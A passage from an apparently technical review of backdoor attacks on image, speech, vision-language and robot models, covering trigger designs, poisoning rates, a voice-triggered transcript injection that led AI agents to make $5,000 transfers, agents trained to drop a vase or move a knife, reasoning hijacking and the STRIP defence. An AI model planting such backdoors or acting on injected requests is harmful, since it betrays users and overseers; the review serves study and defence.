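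The top of the person is behind or under the umbrella, and the umbrella extends past the person on both sides. The attacker searches a training set for pictures that already meet these conditions and changes only the labels, either relabeling the person as a stop sign or deleting the person's bounding box. Any person and any umbrella in this arrangement can then activate the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues tested two YOLO detectors on six phone videos of people with umbrellas. The videos covered distances from 1 to 17 metres, a full turn of the body, indoor light, a backlit corridor, shade and strong sunlight. The detectors mislabelled or missed the person in 98.8% to 99.7% of frames on average. The lowest rate for any video was 95.70%, during the full turn at 5.5 metres. This is the best evidence here for a trigger that survives changes in distance and angle. But the videos total only 98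 seconds and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so thousands of frames are much weaker evidence than thousands of separate photographs.

The detector's internal outputs suggest that it uses both objects. The part of YOLOv3 that processes larger regions gave a high stop-sign score only to the person under the umbrella. The part that processes small regions didn't, probably because they can't contain both the person and the umbrella.

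### The mobile-app exercise

The mobile-app case study in MITRE ATLAS comes from *DeepPayload*, a 2021 paper by Yuanchun Li and co-authors. They trained a small separate network to recognise a trigger object in the camera's picture and attached it to the apps' finished models without retraining them. A switch replaces the model's answer when the object appears. The second network in the BadNets sketch works the same way.

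In tests on five standard models with pictures collected from 30 users, the backdoor succeeded 93.5% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers examined apps from Google Play and found 54 with models they could alter in the same way, including apps for recognising banknotes and checking faces. They modified their own copies and checked that the apps still ran and that the added network recognised the trigger. They didn't change the versions in the store or attack anyone's phone, and a real attacker would still have to get the altered app onto a victim's device.

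### Accidental activation

A trigger object remains recognizable in a camera image because it is large and distinct, which also makes it easy for people to see. Sunglasses may not look suspicious on a sunny street, but they are common there, so someone who knows nothing about the backdoor may activate it by wearing them.

Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks, to measure how often these activated the bandana backdoor. More than half of the accessories did so over 50% of the time. If a door camera sees 500 people a day and 2% of them wear a hat or headband that activates the backdoor half the time, the system would give the target person's name to about five strangers a day, and its owner would probably notice.

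The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training pictures, which taught the model that glasses alone didn't indicate the target person. When the researchers removed those three people from the training data and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

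An attacker can deliberately add such counterexamples to the training data. Adding correctly labelled pictures of people in other bandanas greatly reduced the accidental activations but didn't eliminate them. WaNet's noise mode uses the same idea. However, the attacker needs access to more of the training data and has to guess which similar objects people will wear.

The umbrella backdoor rarely activated in frames where the person and umbrella didn't meet its conditions. The average rate in those frames was between 0.47% and 3.92%, depending on the detector and the attack. The highest rate in a single result was 10.99%, in a video with many positions close to the limits. But the conditions are common. Zhao and colleagues found them in 1,779 of the 118,287 COCO training pictures, about one in 66, and they would occur very often on a rainy street.

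Ordinary testing could therefore expose this backdoor. If the 5,000 validation pictures contain the trigger at the same rate, about 75 show people under umbrellas. Overall detection accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but a developer who checked those pictures separately would probably find people labelled as stop signs.

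## Sounds and voices as triggers

A sound trigger has to reach the model through a microphone. Microphones and people respond to different ranges of sound, so an attacker can look for a trigger that a device records but nobody nearby can hear.

### From sound to spectrogram

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure, and its frequency is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz). To store sound digitally, a device samples it, which means measuring the pressure at regular intervals. It needs more than two measurements per cycle to identify a wave, so a recording with $f_s$ measurements per second holds only frequencies below

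$$f_{\max} = \frac{f_s}{2}$$

Audio sampled at 44.1 kHz, a common rate for music, can contain frequencies up to 22.05 kHz. Speech systems often sample at 16 kHz, which limits them to frequencies up to 8 kHz. People hear almost nothing above 20 kHz, so a tone too high to hear can be added to 44.1 kHz audio only in the narrow band above 20 kHz, and can't be added to 16 kHz audio at all.

If a device sampled a 21 kHz tone at 16 kHz, the samples would look exactly like those of an audible 5 kHz tone, because the 21 kHz tone completes one more full cycle between samples. Recorders normally prevent this by filtering out high frequencies before sampling, so the tone never reaches the model.

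Ultrasound can still get in if the microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to the pressure. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, describes attacks that use this flaw to send hidden voice commands. If the output includes a small squared term, two tones $f_1$ and $f_2$ multiply each other:

$$2\cos(2\pi f_1 t)\cos(2\pi f_2 t) = \cos\big(2\pi (f_1 - f_2)t\big) + \cos\big(2\pi (f_1+f_2)t\big)$$

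Inaudible tones of 40 and 38 kHz would therefore leave a 2 kHz tone in the recording, well below the 8 kHz limit. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) mentions a backdoor attack whose training triggers imitate what a microphone records from such inaudible signals. The attacker needs special equipment to play the signals.

Most speech models work on a spectrogram, or on features calculated from one, rather than directly on the pressure measurements in a recording. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and calculates the strength of each frequency in each window. The result is a picture with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, in which a steady tone is a horizontal line. Many systems then group the frequencies into bands, take logarithms and apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses.

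### An ultrasonic tone

Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used a 21 kHz tone as the trigger for models that recognise single spoken commands. The one-second clips came from either a set of 10 words, with "off" as the target, or a set of 30, with "on" as the target. The researchers first converted the clips from a sampling rate of 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz, because the original rate was too low to represent the tone.

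They varied the tone's length from 20 milliseconds to a full second and put it at the beginning, middle or end of the clip. In most tests of two convolutional networks, they poisoned at most 80 clips, which was 0.59% of the 10-word training data and 0.21% of the 30-word training data. Longer tones worked better, and the position of a long tone made no difference. On the smaller network, a short tone worked worst in the middle, probably because it overlapped with the word. Splitting the short tone into five pieces spread over the clip helped. With 200 poisoned clips, even a 20-millisecond tone in the middle had an attack success rate close to 100%. A third network, which gives more weight to some moments of a clip than to others, was harder to attack.

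The converted clips made this an easy test because raising the sampling rate doesn't add real sound above 8 kHz. The tone was alone in an empty part of the spectrogram, like the unused fourth feature in the road-sign example. Recordings made at 44.1 kHz contain some noise and speech at those frequencies.

The researchers also used a laptop and home cinema speakers to play a one-second tone to an Android phone running a backdoored model. In a silent room, the laptop worked reliably only when it was right next to the phone, while the speakers succeeded more than 80% of the time from up to 1 metre away. When somebody spoke one of the other commands at the same time, the trigger failed because it was quieter than the voice at every distance. An attacker with this equipment could make the phone detect a command nobody had given, but couldn't change the command a user was giving.

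Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the sampling rate or filtering out high frequencies would stop the attack. They also heard a faint click at the start of the tone when they played a triggered clip too loudly.

### Changes of pitch and timbre

A trigger that people can hear avoids the sampling limit, but it has to sound ordinary. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that alter the speaker's voice. The first raises its pitch by $n$ semitones, which multiplies every frequency by $2^{n/12}$. With $n = 5$, a voice at 200 Hz rises to 267 Hz. The attack then adds a short high-pitched signal at the loudest moment, where the voice masks it. The second attack changes the timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note. It uses voice conversion software to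 make every speaker sound like one chosen person.

With 1% of the training clips poisoned, the pitch attack succeeded on 90% to 97% of clips and the timbre attack on 92% to 99.6%, depending on the network and the number of words. When the researchers played the clips through a loudspeaker to a phone half a metre away, the average success rate fell to 53% for the pitch attack and 80% for the timbre attack. They suggest that the phone recorded the high-pitched signal poorly.

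Ten people listened to five clips from each attack and said whether they sounded natural. They accepted the pitch clips in 49 of 50 answers and the timbre and ultrasonic clips in all 50, but rejected every clip from three earlier attacks that used noise, music or sound effects. The ultrasonic tone was still visible on a spectrogram.

These listeners judged whether a voice sounded natural, not whether somebody had changed it. That is the right question for a non-obvious trigger, because a stranger's voice isn't suspicious in itself, though someone who knew the speaker would notice the change at once. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pmeta-TLA* that software can also check for a change of speaker or pitch. Their attack changes the timbre of only part of each clip, and one such trigger succeeded on 97% to 99% of clips in four networks. They describe the result as natural to human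 ears, but report no listening test.

### Sounds in the background

Changing a voice requires access to the recording, so it is of little use against somebody speaking live. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FlowMur*, computed a short sound that an attacker can play at any moment while a person speaks. They set its loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{trigger}}}$$

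Here $P$ is the power of the sound, so at 30 dB the trigger has a thousandth of the power of the speech. The researchers told 20 volunteers about backdoor attacks and asked them to label clips "clean", "suspicious" or "unsure". In each of two tests, 70 of the 100 clips were unaltered.

| Clips | Judged clean |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% |
| Computed sound, 40 dB | 72% |
| Computed sound, 30 dB | 68% |
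| Computed sound, 20 dB | 32% |
| Whistle, fixed position | 19.5% |
| Whistle, varying position | 18% |

Lan and colleagues call the 30 dB trigger imperceptible, but the figures don't quite support this. Each altered group received 200 answers, and the gap of about 10 percentage points between the 30 dB clips and the unaltered ones is roughly three standard errors, so some listeners probably heard something. The whistles did badly although whistling is an everyday sound, perhaps because they occurred in 20 of the 100 clips. Nearly half the answers for those clips were "unsure".

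The attack also worked on live speech. Six people spoke commands while a phone a metre away played the trigger, and the attack success rate was above 79% for each of them. By default, the phone played the trigger at 55 dB, about as loud as the speech. A trigger 30 dB quieter would have been below the room's 38 dB background noise. The listening test is therefore weak evidence of whether the six people would have found the sound suspicious.

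Other researchers have used such triggers on larger models. *Hidden in Plain Sound* uses environmental sounds as triggers in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) attacks language models that accept audio, using noise, speaking speed, accent and emotion as triggers. Its attack succeeded 85.6% of the time on one of these models with 2% of the training data poisoned.

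### A person's own voice

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's voice as the trigger, without altering the audio. The backdoored models transcribe most people normally but give the attacker's output when one particular person speaks. The attacker needs some recordings of the target and access to the model while somebody is adapting it.

The training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to tell 251 speakers apart while it continues to learn transcription:

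$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

In the second phase, it trains on the target's speech with altered transcripts and on other people's speech with correct ones. The researchers used two minutes of real recordings of each target and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. They tested the models only on real recordings from sessions they had kept out of training.

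The targets were five actors, and the altered transcript was the phrase "I am hacked". The table gives the share of the target's clips that three transcription models transcribed as this phrase. The Whisper-medium column gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Target | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 99.5% | 97.0% |
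| Michael Sheen | 67.7% ± 6.6 | 91.7% | 38.1% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% ± 17.6 | 88.7% | 54.6% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% ± 25.1 | 96.0% | 80.8% |

The paper's headline figures, 90.2% and 97.0%, are both for Dench, whose voice worked best in all three models. Krčo and colleagues also used her voice for most of their other experiments, so their settings may suit it. The gap between her voice and the other four was larger in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a language model that takes audio directly, where the success rate was 92.4% for Dench and averaged 20.5% for the others. Dench's results also varied between training runs. The 90.2% mean and its standard deviation imply that the weakest of the three Whisper-medium runs reached only about 74%.

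Limiting the sound to the range of a telephone line, 300 to 3,400 Hz, cut Dench's average to 53.2%, probably because some of the cues to her identity are outside that range. The standard deviation was 49 points, so the backdoor must have failed almost completely in one of the runs.

The backdoor rarely activated for other people. For Whisper-medium, the average rate was 1.7% with Dench as the target and at most 0.8% with the other targets. Similar voices activated it more often. Among the 16 speakers who sounded most like Watts, 10.9% of clips activated her backdoor, and these clips came from 10 of the speakers. In Whisper-large, two speakers with Dench's accent activated her backdoor with 22 of their 40 clips, and no one else with that accent activated it.

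The backdoored models also transcribed less accurately. Whisper-medium's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, rose from 3.5% to 4.2% on one standard test and from 6.7% to 13.2% on another. Anyone who compared the model with the original could notice the loss of accuracy without knowing whose voice was the trigger.

Krčo and colleagues then tried to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing "not". This worked on 35.0% of suitable clips, compared with 3.4% for a clean model. Without the first training phase, the rate was 12.6%. That phase made much less difference to the fixed phrase, which the model could learn from whatever speaker cues it already had.

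### The banking test

In the most serious experiment, the model transcribed Dench's words and added a request to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues passed the transcripts, as user messages, to unaltered AI agents with access to a simulated bank.

Whisper-medium added the request to 93.2% of Dench's clips and to 1.7% of other people's. (The abstract gives 96.9% for Dench, but the results section reports 93.2% as the mean of three runs.) The researchers then gave each agent up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each run. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9% of cases, GPT-4o in 57.3%, Claude Sonnet in 70.8% and Claude Opus in 82.3%. GPT-4o's result varied by about 41 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o is also an older model, so these rates may not apply to newer agents.

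The rates cover only transcripts that already contained the request. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives a money transfer for about 77% of Dench's clips with Opus and 45% with Haiku. An agent that sees only text can't easily tell that its user never asked for the money. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends confirming payments through a separate channel, which would help regardless of what caused the false request.

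### Retraining on clean audio

Krčo and colleagues retrained models with backdoors for Patel and Watts on correctly transcribed speech. These are the success rates before and after:

| Model and target | Before | Parliamentary speech | Celebrity speech without the target | Celebrity speech with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
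| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Further training on any of the three datasets almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, so this attack mainly threatens people who use a downloaded model without training it further. In Qwen, only training on speech that included the target's voice reliably removed the backdoor, and a defender wouldn't normally know whose voice to include. The test covered two targets but not Dench, whose backdoor was the strongest.

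Disguising the speaker's voice before the model receives it also worked at first. One method reduced the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium to 7.3% for Patel and 3.4% for Watts. When the attacker added disguised speech to the training data, the rates rose to 74.0% and 99.1%.

### Whether a voice counts as an inserted trigger

The target's voice meets the four conditions for a trigger, although it only loosely meets the one about normal behaviour because the model makes extra transcription errors. But nobody inserts this trigger, and the attacker may have no contact with the system after training. The attack therefore fits the MITRE ATLAS entry on poisoning a model, but not the one on inserting a trigger.

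Krčo and colleagues describe their backdoor as the first to use a target's unmodified speech as the trigger. Cai and colleagues had already trained a model to respond to a chosen person's timbre. That person might have activated the backdoor just by talking, but the researchers tested it with converted clips. Krčo and colleagues add evidence that real speech from the target works, even when the recording wasn't in the training data. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* and the umbrella trigger can also activate without an attacker present, but they aren't tied to a particular person.

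Because the attacker adds nothing to the audio, there is no foreign sound for a filter to remove, and nobody can tell from the transcript that the speaker's identity caused the output. But the attacker doesn't control when the target activates the backdoor, which could happen on the first day, perhaps while somebody is checking the transcripts. To choose the moment, the attacker could play a recording of the target to the microphone, which would be trigger insertion in the ordinary sense, using the same backdoored model.

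## Image triggers in models that write or act

An image classifier outputs a class from a fixed list, so a trigger can only change which class it outputs. A vision-language model writes free text about an image, and a robot's model outputs a series of movements. A trigger can do more in these models, but its success is harder to define.

### How a picture becomes an answer

A vision-language model works in three steps. First, an image encoder turns the image $I$ into feature vectors. Second, a connector, usually a small network, converts them into vectors $z$ of the kind the language model uses for words. Third, the language model processes $z$ together with the user's question $q$ and writes the answer $y$ one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

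$$p(y \mid q, I) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1},\, q,\, z)$$

An attacker who wants the model to output an exact sentence needs every token to be right. If the sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 99%, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 82%. But each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens, so once a trigger has made the model write "I'm sorry, but", the rest of a refusal becomes much more likely.

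### Strings, judgements and actions

An attacker's goal is easiest to check when it is an exact string, because a program can compare the model's answer with the target. A changed judgement is harder to check because it can be phrased in many ways. For example, a model that screens pictures might call a dangerous one safe, or a model might describe a car as a banana. With a robot, the attacker may want a completed action, such as moving a knife onto a sofa. The text from the robot's model doesn't show whether this happened, because the model could output the plan as text and the robot could then drop the knife.

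*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models, has five targets, each with its own test:

| Target | What the trigger should cause | Test for success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A fixed refusal | The answer matches it exactly |
| Added sentence | A normal answer plus a fixed sentence | The answer ends with exactly that sentence |
| Jailbreak | Compliance with a harmful request | The answer starts with "Sure, here is" |
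| Changed concept | "Banana" in place of "car" | The answer contains the substituted word |
| Changed image | An answer about the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture shows | The answer mentions the Mona Lisa |

The jailbreak test checks only the opening words, so it would count an answer that starts with the phrase even if the rest gives no harmful information. The unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 model passed the test on 35.6% of harmful requests. One backdoored version passed on 32.3% with the trigger and 26.1% without it. The 32.3% is lower than the unpoisoned model's rate, so by itself it is not evidence of even a weak backdoor.

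Normal behaviour is harder to measure too. The captioning score of Qwen2.5-VL, the other model in the benchmark, rose from 37.6 to about 138 after the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors. The researchers warn that this score can change a great deal with the format and style of the captions. Both models lost about 1.5 points on questions about images. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on only the same clean examples would show how much of each change came from the backdoor.

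### Text and image triggers compared

The *BackdoorVLM* researchers tested three text triggers, five image triggers and four that combine text with an image. They trained each model on 20,000 clean examples plus about 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. The training changed the connector and the language model but not the image encoder. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Added sentence, LLaVA | Added sentence, Qwen | "Banana", LLaVA | "Banana", Qwen |
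|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd word in the question | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Small patch of noise | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 19.9% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.1% | 23.4% |
| Blended cartoon | 97.3% | 64.3% | 93.5% | 29.9% | 70.2% | 36.3% |

The researchers conclude that image triggers are less stable than text triggers and depend more on the model. The table supports both points, at least for two models at this poisoning rate. On LLaVA, the blended cartoon worked almost as well as a word, but on Qwen it worked much worse. But text triggers weren't reliable for every target. A whole-sentence trigger made Qwen write "banana" only 18.2% of the time.

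One proposed explanation is that models learn a change to a large area more easily than a patch. This fits the results for the blended cartoon and for a trigger that replaced the entire picture, which made LLaVA refuse 99.9% of the time. It doesn't fit the results for the stripes, which cover the whole image and failed about as badly as the patch. The researchers attribute that failure to the models' robustness to frequency-domain triggers.

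Their own results at a higher poisoning rate count against this. With about 5% of the data poisoned, the stripes made LLaVA refuse 98.8% of the time and add the sentence 99.8% of the time, and the patch did so 99.0% and 98.3% of the time. Training for longer on the 1% data also made the patch more effective for targets that only concern text. LLaVA could therefore learn both triggers, but it needed more poisoned examples or longer training. The researchers ran the 5% comparison of image triggers only on LLaVA, so it doesn't show whether Qwen would improve in the same way.

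How the trigger reaches the language model may also matter. A trigger word reaches it directly, but an image trigger passes through an encoder that this training left unchanged. In another test with the patch at 5%, training the encoder as well raised the success rate for the Mona Lisa target from 59.5% to 98.4% and for "banana" from 64.8% to 77.1%. Refusals were already at 99.3%, so leaving the encoder unchanged mainly reduced success on targets that depend on what the picture shows.

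A higher poisoning rate doesn't always make a patch effective as a trigger. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports results for a Llama vision model with 5% of the data poisoned. A trigger word succeeded every time and a patch at random positions succeeded 86.92% of the time, but another version of the patch succeeded only 1.89% of the time.

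### When text and image appear together

The benchmark's researchers also planted backdoors using poisoned examples that each contained both a trigger word and an image patch. The trained models responded only to the word. For LLaVA's refusals, the word without the patch worked 100% of the time, while the patch without the word never worked. The researchers conclude that these models prioritize text.

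But the training gave the models no reason to learn the patch. As with the shortcuts in classifiers, once the word predicts the refusal perfectly, there is no error left for the patch to reduce. The researchers then added counterexamples that contained only one of the two triggers and kept their normal answers. These are the refusal rates afterwards:

| Model and trigger pair | Word alone | Patch alone | Both |
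|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, odd word and noise patch | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA, computed text and patch | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, odd word and noise patch | 9.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% |

In the last two rows, the model had learned to require both the patch and the text. Qwen did this with the same kind of noise patch that had reached only 5.2% by itself, so the language model was receiving information about the patch. The counterexamples gave Qwen more training on the patch, which probably helped. In the first row, LLaVA still relied on the word, so a preference for text remains, but its strength depends on the model, the patch and the training examples.

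Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *TrojanMaxxing* that faint image triggers, which changed each pixel by at most 4 levels, also activated backdoors in vision-language models at high rates. In the same study, inspecting the weights flagged every altered model.

### A knife and a vase in a simulated home

In an embodied agent, a vision-language model controls a robot or a simulated body, looking at the scene again before choosing each action. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, trained such agents to abandon their instructions when a particular object came into view. In one simulated home, when the agent saw a knife, it picked it up and put it on the sofa. In another, the agent picked up a vase and dropped it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. All the experiments ran in simulation.

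The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the simulated home ended up in the state the attacker wanted. They also measured how often the agent began the attack when the object wasn't there. Ordinary training on a mixture of normal and attack examples caused many false alarms, so they added a second training phase with pairs of pictures that differed only in whether the object was present.

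| Model and object | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks completed | False alarms before second phase | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 18% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 34% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0% |
| InternVL3, knife | 23% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| InternVL3, vase | 26% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0% |

The agents completed the attacker's task far more often than their ordinary ones. The attacker's task was always the same, while the ordinary tasks varied, so this doesn't mean that the backdoor made the agents more capable. The two success rates may also cover different sets of scenarios. Each test had 100 scenarios with the object, which can't give a rate of 77.9%, so the researchers may have left some out, perhaps those in which the agent never saw the object.

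An agent can start an attack without finishing it, so counting the first wrong move as success can overstate how often attacks succeed. Zhan and colleagues measured the start separately with an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls if the agent misses the trigger or reacts without it. When they trained Qwen2-VL only on the paired pictures, its F1 score in the knife test was 0.993, but it completed just 58.1% of the attacks because it often recognised the knife and then failed to carry it to the sofa.

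The knife was also easier to recognize in the test than it would be in a real kitchen, because the simulator drew labelled boxes around relevant objects. The vase test had no boxes, and one of the main reasons for failure was that the vase was small or partly hidden.

### Robot arms

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. When the trigger, a solid object, was in the scene, the robot was supposed to ignore the instruction and complete the attacker's task, for example by moving a cup instead of a bowl.

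With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the robots completed the attacker's whole task in 78.2% of cases on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. Without the trigger, average success on ordinary tasks was 72.2% for the oldest model and 91.1% to 93.2% for the other three, about 3 to 4 percentage points below published figures for clean models. Those published tests may have used slightly different procedures.

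The attack succeeded least often on the longest tasks, at 64.0% to 71.4%. This may be because small failures add up. A robot that completes each of four stages 94% of the time finishes all four only 78% of the time.

Part of the improvement came from the object. The researchers computed its surface pattern, size and position using the unaltered model, then trained the backdoor. An object designed this way could in principle work as an adversarial example on a clean model, but they report a 0% success rate for clean models on the attacker's task. They also trained separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned examples, which requires control of the training. The 1% poisoning rate therefore doesn't mean that somebody who only supplied 1% of the data could get the same result.

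The 78.2% figure comes entirely from simulation. Huang and colleagues also ran trials on a real robot and report that the trigger redirected it to perform the attacker's task.

Many other robot studies count any failed task as a success for the attacker, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrapVLA*. By that measure, *BadVLA* (2025) reports success rates of up to 98.3% with a stick as the trigger. Causing any failure is much easier than making a robot complete a chosen task, which requires it to get every stage right. An unfamiliar object could also make a robot with a clean model fail, so the failure rate should be compared with that of a clean model shown the same object. Liu and colleagues set an intermediate goal, causing a particular failure such as gripping an object off-centre, though they use text triggers.

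An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, also try to make the robot fail, but their triggers, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, are less conspicuous than a new object. They tested the attack in LIBERO and on a real Franka robot arm. Open drawers are common in kitchens, so the owner may activate the drawer trigger by accident, as with the umbrella.

### Logical rules and reachable targets

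A model that reasons before it answers might detect that a trigger has led it to a strange conclusion. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* In their system, a network recognises something in an image, and a fixed logical program works out the answer from it. The system doesn't write out its reasoning as a language model does.

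In one task, the network reads a handwritten digit $a$ and the program multiplies it by a given number $c$ from 0 to 9. The attacker can put a trigger on the image but can't change $c$ or the program. The trigger can therefore only make the network misread the digit. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target $t$ as the largest share of cases in which one misread digit would produce it:

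$$R(t) = \max_{a}\; P_c(a \times c = t)$$

If the target is 0, the trigger can make the network read every digit as 0, and the product is 0 whatever $c$ is, so $R(0) = 1$. If the target is 24, reading the digit as 3 works only when $c$ is 8, which happens about one time in ten. No two digits multiply to 13, so $R(13) = 0$.

They compared this system with an ordinary network that had the same image encoder, and poisoned 10% of the training data. These are the results for a BadNets patch, including a second task in which the system chooses what a car should do:

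| Target | Reachability | ASR, ordinary network | ASR, with logical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 0 | 1.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Product of 24 | 0.1 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Product of 13 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% |
| Stop the car | 1.0 | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Drive forward and stop at once | 0 | 99.7% | 0% |

The ordinary network's results for 24 and 13 varied greatly over five runs. The 59.9% is consistent with the attack working in three runs and failing in two. But the logical program's results follow the reachability closely, and the pattern was similar for other triggers that worked on these tasks.

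The program didn't stop the network from learning the trigger. Triggered images formed their own group in feature space even when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data. The program blocked only answers that broke its rules. It prevented commands for a car to drive forward and stop at the same time, but it allowed a needless stop because that is a valid command. Most harmful sentences and robot movements are also valid outputs, so rules of this kind would block few of them unless somebody designed the rules to cover those outputs.

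### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps need not follow fixed rules, and they can become part of the backdoor. The agents in the knife experiment wrote sentences such as "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law" before they attacked. This reasoning helped carry out the attack, but it would have alarmed anyone who read it.

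Other attacks could be less obvious. *ReShift* (2026) presents a backdoor that redirects both a vision-language model's chain of thought and its answer. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack that trains a model to reason correctly and then give a wrong answer, so checking only the reasoning would reveal no mistake.

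The most direct evidence on longer reasoning comes from a small text-only model. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), the attack success rate on mathematics problems rose with the length of the chain of thought, reaching 87.0% for chains of more than 1,500 tokens. This counts against the hope that longer reasoning will help a model resist a backdoor. It doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes the trigger more effective, because the long and short chains may have come from different problems, and the trigger itself may have made some chains longer. Running one backdoored model on the same triggered inputs with different reasoning limits would separate these explanations.

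## Detecting and disrupting triggers

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so each defence relies on something that many triggers have in common. It may work well against triggers with that property and fail completely against others. The mitigations in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue include five that a defender could use here:

| Mitigation | What the defender does | What it relies on |
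|---|---|---|
| Input detection | Flags suspicious inputs | The model reacts differently when somebody disturbs a triggered input |
| Input restoration | Cleans every input before the model receives it | The trigger is more fragile than the rest of the input |
| Model hardening | Retrains the model or removes parts of it | The backdoor is weaker than the model's ordinary skills |
| Ensembles | Compares the answers of several models | The models don't share the backdoor |
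| Validation | Tests the model before use | A tester can find the trigger or something close to it |

### Blending the input with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the trigger working on any image. If a small square makes a model read every digit as 7, the model should still output 7 when an image containing the square is mixed with another digit. Its prediction should be uncertain when a clean 8 is mixed with a 5.

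STRIP makes $N$ copies of each incoming image and blends each copy with a different clean image that the defender has kept. The model then gives a probability $p_{n,c}$ to every class $c$ for every blended copy $n$. The score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

With four classes, the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have an entropy of 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2. The probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of only 0.24 bits. If the average entropy over all the blended copies is that low, the image probably contains a trigger.

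The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each copy, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring how random the predicted classes are. If the model predicted "5", "3" and "0" for three copies with complete confidence, the score would be zero even though the predictions differed. The method therefore relies on blending to make the model unsure about clean images, which it usually does.

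The defender has no triggered images, so they must set the threshold using clean ones. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the entropies follow a normal distribution, a threshold of about 0.28 wrongly flags 1% of clean images.

At that false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in four of the five main tests, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. In the fifth, which used a square trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's abstract gives an overall figure below 1%. For road signs, ten blended copies of each image were enough, and checking them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

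STRIP also detected a cartoon trigger blended over the whole image, so it isn't limited to small triggers. However, the trigger has to work on most images for STRIP to detect it. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The trigger succeeded on 98.20% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but a defender with only clean images couldn't set a reliable threshold. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP appears ineffective in this case.

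All five main tests used a fixed pattern. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) later tested STRIP on a wider range of CIFAR-10 backdoors. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger | STRIP's AUROC |
|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.989 |
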